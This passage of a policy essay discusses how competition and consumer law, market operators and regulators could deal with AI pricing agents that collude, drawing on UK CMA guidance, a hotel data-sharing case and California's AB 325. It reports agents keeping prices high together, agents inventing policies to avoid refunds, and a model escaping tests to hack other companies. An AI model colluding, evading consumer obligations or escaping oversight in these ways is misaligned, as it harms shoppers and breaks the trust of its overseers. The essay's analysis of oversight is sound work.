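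It would be safer for a public authority to keep a list of excluded owners than for marketplaces to share one. Marketplaces compete with one another, and a joint blacklist could shut out an honest seller everywhere at once. The UK already has a similar list for government contracts. According to the CMA's *Short guide to cartels and leniency for businesses*, a minister can investigate firms that took part in a cartel and consider adding them to a central debarment list.

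An owner who runs an openly available model on its own computer avoids any monitoring by the developer, and no outside company holds a second copy of the messages. In Keppo and colleagues' study, agents running on an open model kept prices high, so collusion doesn't require the newest technology. The marketplace can still check what these agents send and charge, whatever model they use. It can't check private channels, such as a phone call between the owners, so it has to rely on price screens for those.

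The operator may also prefer high prices. With a 10% commission, it earns about $140 a round whether the charger shops compete or charge $19.20, but about $148 when both charge roughly $17.25. An operator that cared only about commission would stop the most extreme collusion and tolerate the rest. This is a good reason for someone outside the marketplace to supervise its enforcement.

### What UK law can do now

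In March 2026 the CMA published guidance on AI agents and consumer law. Osborne Clarke's *CMA trains crosshairs on pricing algorithms and AI agents in the UK* (2026) explains that a business is responsible for its agent's actions as it is for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. This rule helps when agents hire one another, because the company that dealt with the shopper can't simply blame a subcontractor.

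Competition law probably leads to the same result. *Horizontal Guidance* already compares a firm's pricing algorithm to an employee. But Alex Stratakis, a competition lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion*, says only that businesses "may likewise be ultimately responsible" for what AI agents do. According to the CMA, a company that supplies pricing software can also be liable, for example if it passes confidential information between rival customers.

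Consumer law and competition law cover different harms. Consumer law could address the policies that agents in the Harvard experiment invented to avoid paying refunds. A high price that the shop displays clearly is normally a matter for competition law.

A firm that breaks competition law can face a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, which may be too little to deter a small shop that sells only chargers. At a price of $19.20, the shop takes in about $704 a round, and the extra profit from colluding is about a sixth of that. The maximum fine therefore equals roughly seven months of extra profit, so a shop that colludes for two years still gains even if it is certain to receive that fine. For a shop that gets only a fifth of its sales from chargers, the maximum fine equals about three years of extra profit.

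Breaking these rules can have consequences beyond fines. Knights' *CMA investigation into hotel data sharing* notes that victims can claim damages and that courts can disqualify directors for up to 15 years. Individuals can also face criminal prosecution for some cartels.

The CMA changed its leniency policy in October 2025 to favour firms that report early. Only a firm that applies first, and before the CMA has begun to investigate, is guaranteed immunity from fines, prosecution, director disqualification and exclusion from public contracts (CMA, *Cartels*, 2025). A firm that applies first but after an investigation has started is unlikely to get more than 75% off its fine. Later applicants can get at most 50% off (CMA, *Applications for leniency and no-action in cartel cases*, 2025).

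Leniency gives owners a reason to read their agents' messages promptly. If the two charger agents have exchanged emails about a minimum price, the first owner to notice can report it and leave the other to pay. Only firms and individuals can apply for leniency, so an agent that finds such evidence can only tell its owner. The policy expressly covers indirect exchanges of information through a shared algorithm. But it doesn't help with tacit collusion, because the firm must admit taking part in an agreement or concerted practice.

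The CMA says that over the years it has started about half of its cases itself, while the rest began with a leniency application. It screens markets for algorithmic collusion and offers informants up to £250,000, which might appeal to an engineer who has seen a pricing agent's logs. Osborne Clarke reports that the CMA may also gain the power to request demonstrations of algorithms. It could then replay an episode with a shop's own agent, which an outside auditor can do only if the owner agrees.

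Anyone who knows or suspects that the CMA is investigating must also preserve relevant documents, or risk a fine. Some agents overwrite their notes every round, so a shop in this position should stop its agent from doing so. But the duty doesn't require firms to keep logs beforehand, so a shop that never recorded its agent's messages may have nothing to preserve.

### Reaching agents on the open web

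A regulator can influence agents on the open web through the companies that supply them. Before Meta launched its assistant Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, the CMA discussed the product with the company for several weeks. According to the CMA (2026), Meta made its terms and conditions fairer to consumers, and the discussions are continuing. The CMA expects suppliers to explain an agent's limitations, to let users control how much it can do alone, and to avoid surprising terms about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

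Meta had told the CMA about its plans, wanted to enter the British market, and could face a large fine. A small company abroad, or a hobbyist who releases an agent for free, may be much harder to reach. The CMA has asked consumers to report problems with Muse and other agents through an online form, which could help it find suppliers that never contacted it.

Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine firms for breaching consumer law without going to court. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, counts 20 investigations in the first 18 months. Since April 2026, the CMA has imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered firms to give customers more than £2.3 million in redress. But a regulator that opens only 20 investigations across the whole economy has to be selective. It can deal with one supplier whose agent serves millions of people much more easily than with thousands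 of shops that have each set up their own agents.

### The hotel investigation

The CMA has been investigating Hilton, IHG, Marriott and CoStar since 24 February 2026. It suspects that the three hotel companies shared competitively sensitive information through STR, an analytics tool owned by CoStar. The CMA hasn't alleged that AI agents were involved, but the case tests how the law applies to a shared source of data.

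STR gives hotels data on occupancy, average room rates, revenue per available room and future demand. The law firm Watson Farley & Williams says STR has anonymised hotel data for more than 25 years. Hotels can compare themselves with a selected group of competitors, and STR has rules to stop them from working out any single hotel's figures. Bisnow's *UK Watchdog Investigating Hoteliers, CoStar Over Data Sharing* reports that CoStar said it was "surprised" by the CMA's interest in such a long-standing service.

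The outcome will matter to any marketplace that gives sellers pooled data. If sharing anonymised averages can break the law, operators will need to average over larger groups, use older figures, or both. The CMA said in its press release that sharing sensitive information makes it easier for rivals to predict each other's behaviour and coordinate. That can happen even if the data doesn't name any hotel.

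The CMA has not yet decided whether it has enough evidence to accuse anyone. Its case page, *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026), originally gave August 2026 as the end of the first round of evidence gathering. Knights says this phase is now likely to last until January 2027. If the CMA then issues a formal statement of objections, the companies can respond in writing and in person before it decides the case.

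The first phase alone will therefore take about 11 months. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, two identical agents needed an average of 195 rounds to settle on a high price, which would take about eight days if they changed their prices every hour. A public investigation can punish collusion and compensate people afterwards, but it can't replace a market operator that acts while the agents are trading.

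### Measures in the United States

California has gone further than most states by passing a law that covers shared pricing algorithms in every industry. Other states and cities have concentrated on rental housing, according to *AB 325 and SB 763* by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith. California's law, Assembly Bill 325, took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers "common" pricing algorithms, which have two or more users and use competitors' data.

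CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025) lists the main changes. No one may use or distribute a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. Anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm also may not coerce another person into adopting the price it recommends. A company that sold the same pricing agent to both charger shops could break the second rule by threatening to cut off a shop that ignored the agent's recommended price.

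The law also makes it easier to start a case. A plaintiff has to describe facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but doesn't have to rule out that the firms acted independently. This could be the most useful part of the law for cases about agents, because a shopper can usually see only prices at the start, while the messages that might prove an agreement are in the firms' logs. If the case gets past the first stage, the court can order the firms to hand over their records. Whether this easier standard applies in federal courts is still unsettled, according to Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026).

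A companion law raised the penalties. Criminal fines can now exceed $6 million for a business and reach $1 million for an individual, and prosecutors can seek civil fines of up to $1 million, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*.

The new law still does little about tacit collusion. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that a violation requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may not prohibit much that was previously legal. Legislators considered stricter versions. One would have banned any pricing algorithm that used or had learned from competitors' private data. Another would have prohibited firms from using a common algorithm when they knew, or should have known, that others used it. That version might have covered two shops that knowingly rented the same pricing agent,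 but also a lot of ordinary software.

Two proposals in Congress could make AI developers answer for harm to people who never used their products. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan announced the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). In November, three representatives, including one Republican, released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from the developers of the most advanced models, with civil penalties for violations, and would let states adopt stronger rules. The sponsors were still asking experts for comments on the bill's text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

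Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The bill had not become law by early December, and most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

It isn't clear whether such a law would help the shopper who pays $19.20. Its sponsors talk about models that escape from tests and hack other companies, as in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, and a court might not treat a high price as an action against anyone. Developer liability would also move some responsibility away from the shop, even though the shop chose the agent, wrote its instructions and kept the extra profit. Developer liability makes more sense as an addition to the owner's liability than as a replacement.

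### When there is no agreement to prosecute

None of these laws clearly covers two agents that keep prices high just by responding to each other. The economist Joseph Harrington, whose work the CMA cites, argued in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018) that American law doesn't prohibit collusion by programs that learn to collude without human help, because the law requires an agreement. He proposed banning certain kinds of pricing algorithm, such as those that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for cutting.

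The proposal relies on investigators being able to feed a price cut into a program and see what it does, since they can't test how a human manager would have reacted to the same cut.

In the charger market, an investigator could tell shop B's agent that shop A has cut its price from $19.20 to $16.50. If B wanted only to maximise its profit in the current round, it would charge about $15.50. If B drops to $14.70 and returns to $19.20 once A does, it looks as though B is punishing A. But $14.70 is only 80 cents below $15.50, and a shop that paid $8 per charger instead of $10 would charge about $14.70 just to maximise its current profit. The investigator therefore needs to know each shop's costs, and a shop that faces a ban has a reason to understate them.

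Language models make the test harder because the investigator has to repeat it many times. A small change to the agent's instructions can also change the result, so the ban would have to apply to the model and its instructions together. A shop that edits the instructions every week would need a new test every week, or at least random checks.

The legislator also has to decide how broad the ban should be. Price matching can keep both shops at $19.20, but shoppers generally like it, and a ban could take away real discounts. Harrington's approach seems most promising for a short list of clearly harmful patterns that investigators can reproduce in tests.

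Another proposal is to make firms liable for the outcome, regardless of how their agents reached it. A shop that charged more than the competitive price would have to pay back the difference. The authorities would not need to prove intent or look inside the agent, but the rule would depend entirely on their estimate of the competitive price. If they set it $1 too low, an honest shop selling chargers would owe $47 a round, about a fifth of its profit. They could allow a $2 margin for error, but then both shops could charge about $16.70 and earn $296 each, compared with $223 under competition. The rule would also penalize firms whose agents are simply bad at pricing.

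A market investigation avoids some of these problems because the CMA doesn't have to find anyone at fault. It can examine why prices are high and order changes to the market, such as limiting what rival agents can see of each other. An error in the estimated price matters less because no fine depends on it. But a full investigation often takes more than a year, and the firms usually keep what they earned in the meantime, which weakens deterrence.

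Market rules are probably the best starting point for tacit collusion, with the CMA left to investigate where they fail. A ban on particular algorithms could follow once tests can reliably distinguish punishment from competition. Strict liability for high prices would be hard to apply fairly, except perhaps in markets where a regulator already knows the firms' costs.

### Will firms adopt these designs voluntarily?

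Firms are likely to adopt the designs that protect them from their own agents. A spending limit stops an agent from ordering 1,000 chargers by mistake, and a log helps show who is at fault for an error. Google and Mastercard developed mandate systems without waiting for a law. The protective designs also take little computing power.

It is harder to get businesses to adopt designs that mainly protect excluded parties. An outside audit costs money and exposes trade secrets, and if it works, a colluding shop loses the extra $117 a round it was earning. Receipts from the other party to a deal have the same problem. Some agents available to millions of people lack even basic disclosure, as Amazon's disputes with Perplexity and Meta show.

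Firms can also benefit from secrecy itself. A firm's logs may prove its innocence, but they may also give a regulator evidence against it. A firm that worries more about being incriminated will keep as few records as it can. Leniency for firms that report violations gives them a reason to keep records, since a firm can report only what it knows about. A marketplace that presumes wrongdoing when records are missing also gives them a reason.

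Insurers may demand some of these designs. A company that insures a shop against its agent's mistakes has good reason to insist on spending limits, identity checks and logs. It has less reason to care about tacit collusion, because high prices make its customer more profitable and less likely to file a claim.

Buyers have a stronger interest in low prices, but only large ones can set conditions. A government or supermarket chain can refuse to trade with wholesalers that won't open their agents' records to an auditor. Shopping assistants could help individual buyers by favouring marketplaces with independent audits, as long as the companies running the assistants don't earn commissions from marketplaces without them.

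Voluntary adoption will therefore probably help owners learn more about what their agents do, but leave shoppers and excluded rivals still dependent on a market operator or the law.

### Too much power for the overseers

These designs give whoever enforces the rules the power to identify every agent, read its messages and exclude its owner. The main objection is that market operators or governments will use this power for other purposes.

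A marketplace operator may sell its own products, as Amazon does. If it owned one of the two charger shops, it could use the log to look up what its rival pays for stock. It could also suspend the rival on a doubtful charge of collusion. With the rival gone, the operator's shop would do best by charging about $18 and would earn around $552 a round instead of $223. The increase is far more than it could gain from colluding, and easily makes up for the lost commission of about $69. Shoppers would pay over $3 more.

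A government could use the same records to find out what people buy, whom they do business with, or which company supplies a political opponent. It could also ask a marketplace to exclude lawful businesses it dislikes. Existing technology would allow these uses if the government had a broader reason for opening the log.

The hotel investigation illustrates a related danger, that collecting sensitive information in one place can help competitors coordinate if it reaches them in a usable form. A badly protected log of every shop's messages would be a more powerful source of such information than anything the CMA suspects in that case.

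Supporters of oversight can reply that the designs needn't put all this power in one place, because two independent bodies can split the names and keys between them. This protects well against a thief or a greedy operator, but less well against a government that can give orders to both bodies. Keeping less information is more reliable in that case, because a body can't hand over text it has deleted. The system can also usually do without shoppers' names, since shoppers are unlikely to form a cartel.

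Access rules should limit why a search can be made and how much it can cover. A complaint about the price of chargers may justify opening three months of messages between two pricing agents, but not searching every message that mentions a shop's owner. The body that approves searches should publish how many requests it receives and refuses. If it refuses none over several years, it probably isn't checking them properly.

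Outside review matters most when a marketplace excludes a seller. The CMA has to tell a firm its objections and hear the firm's reply before making a final decision on a suspected infringement. A marketplace can't take months over every suspicious price, but it can impose refundable fines immediately and hold an independent hearing before any long exclusion. If the marketplace operator competes with the seller, someone else should decide the case from the start.

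This review is most needed on marketplaces that sellers can't afford to leave. If a charger shop could earn only 10% of its usual profit elsewhere, exclusion would cost it about $200 a round. The threat of exclusion therefore strongly deters collusion, but a wrongful exclusion could put an honest shop out of business before its appeal is heard.
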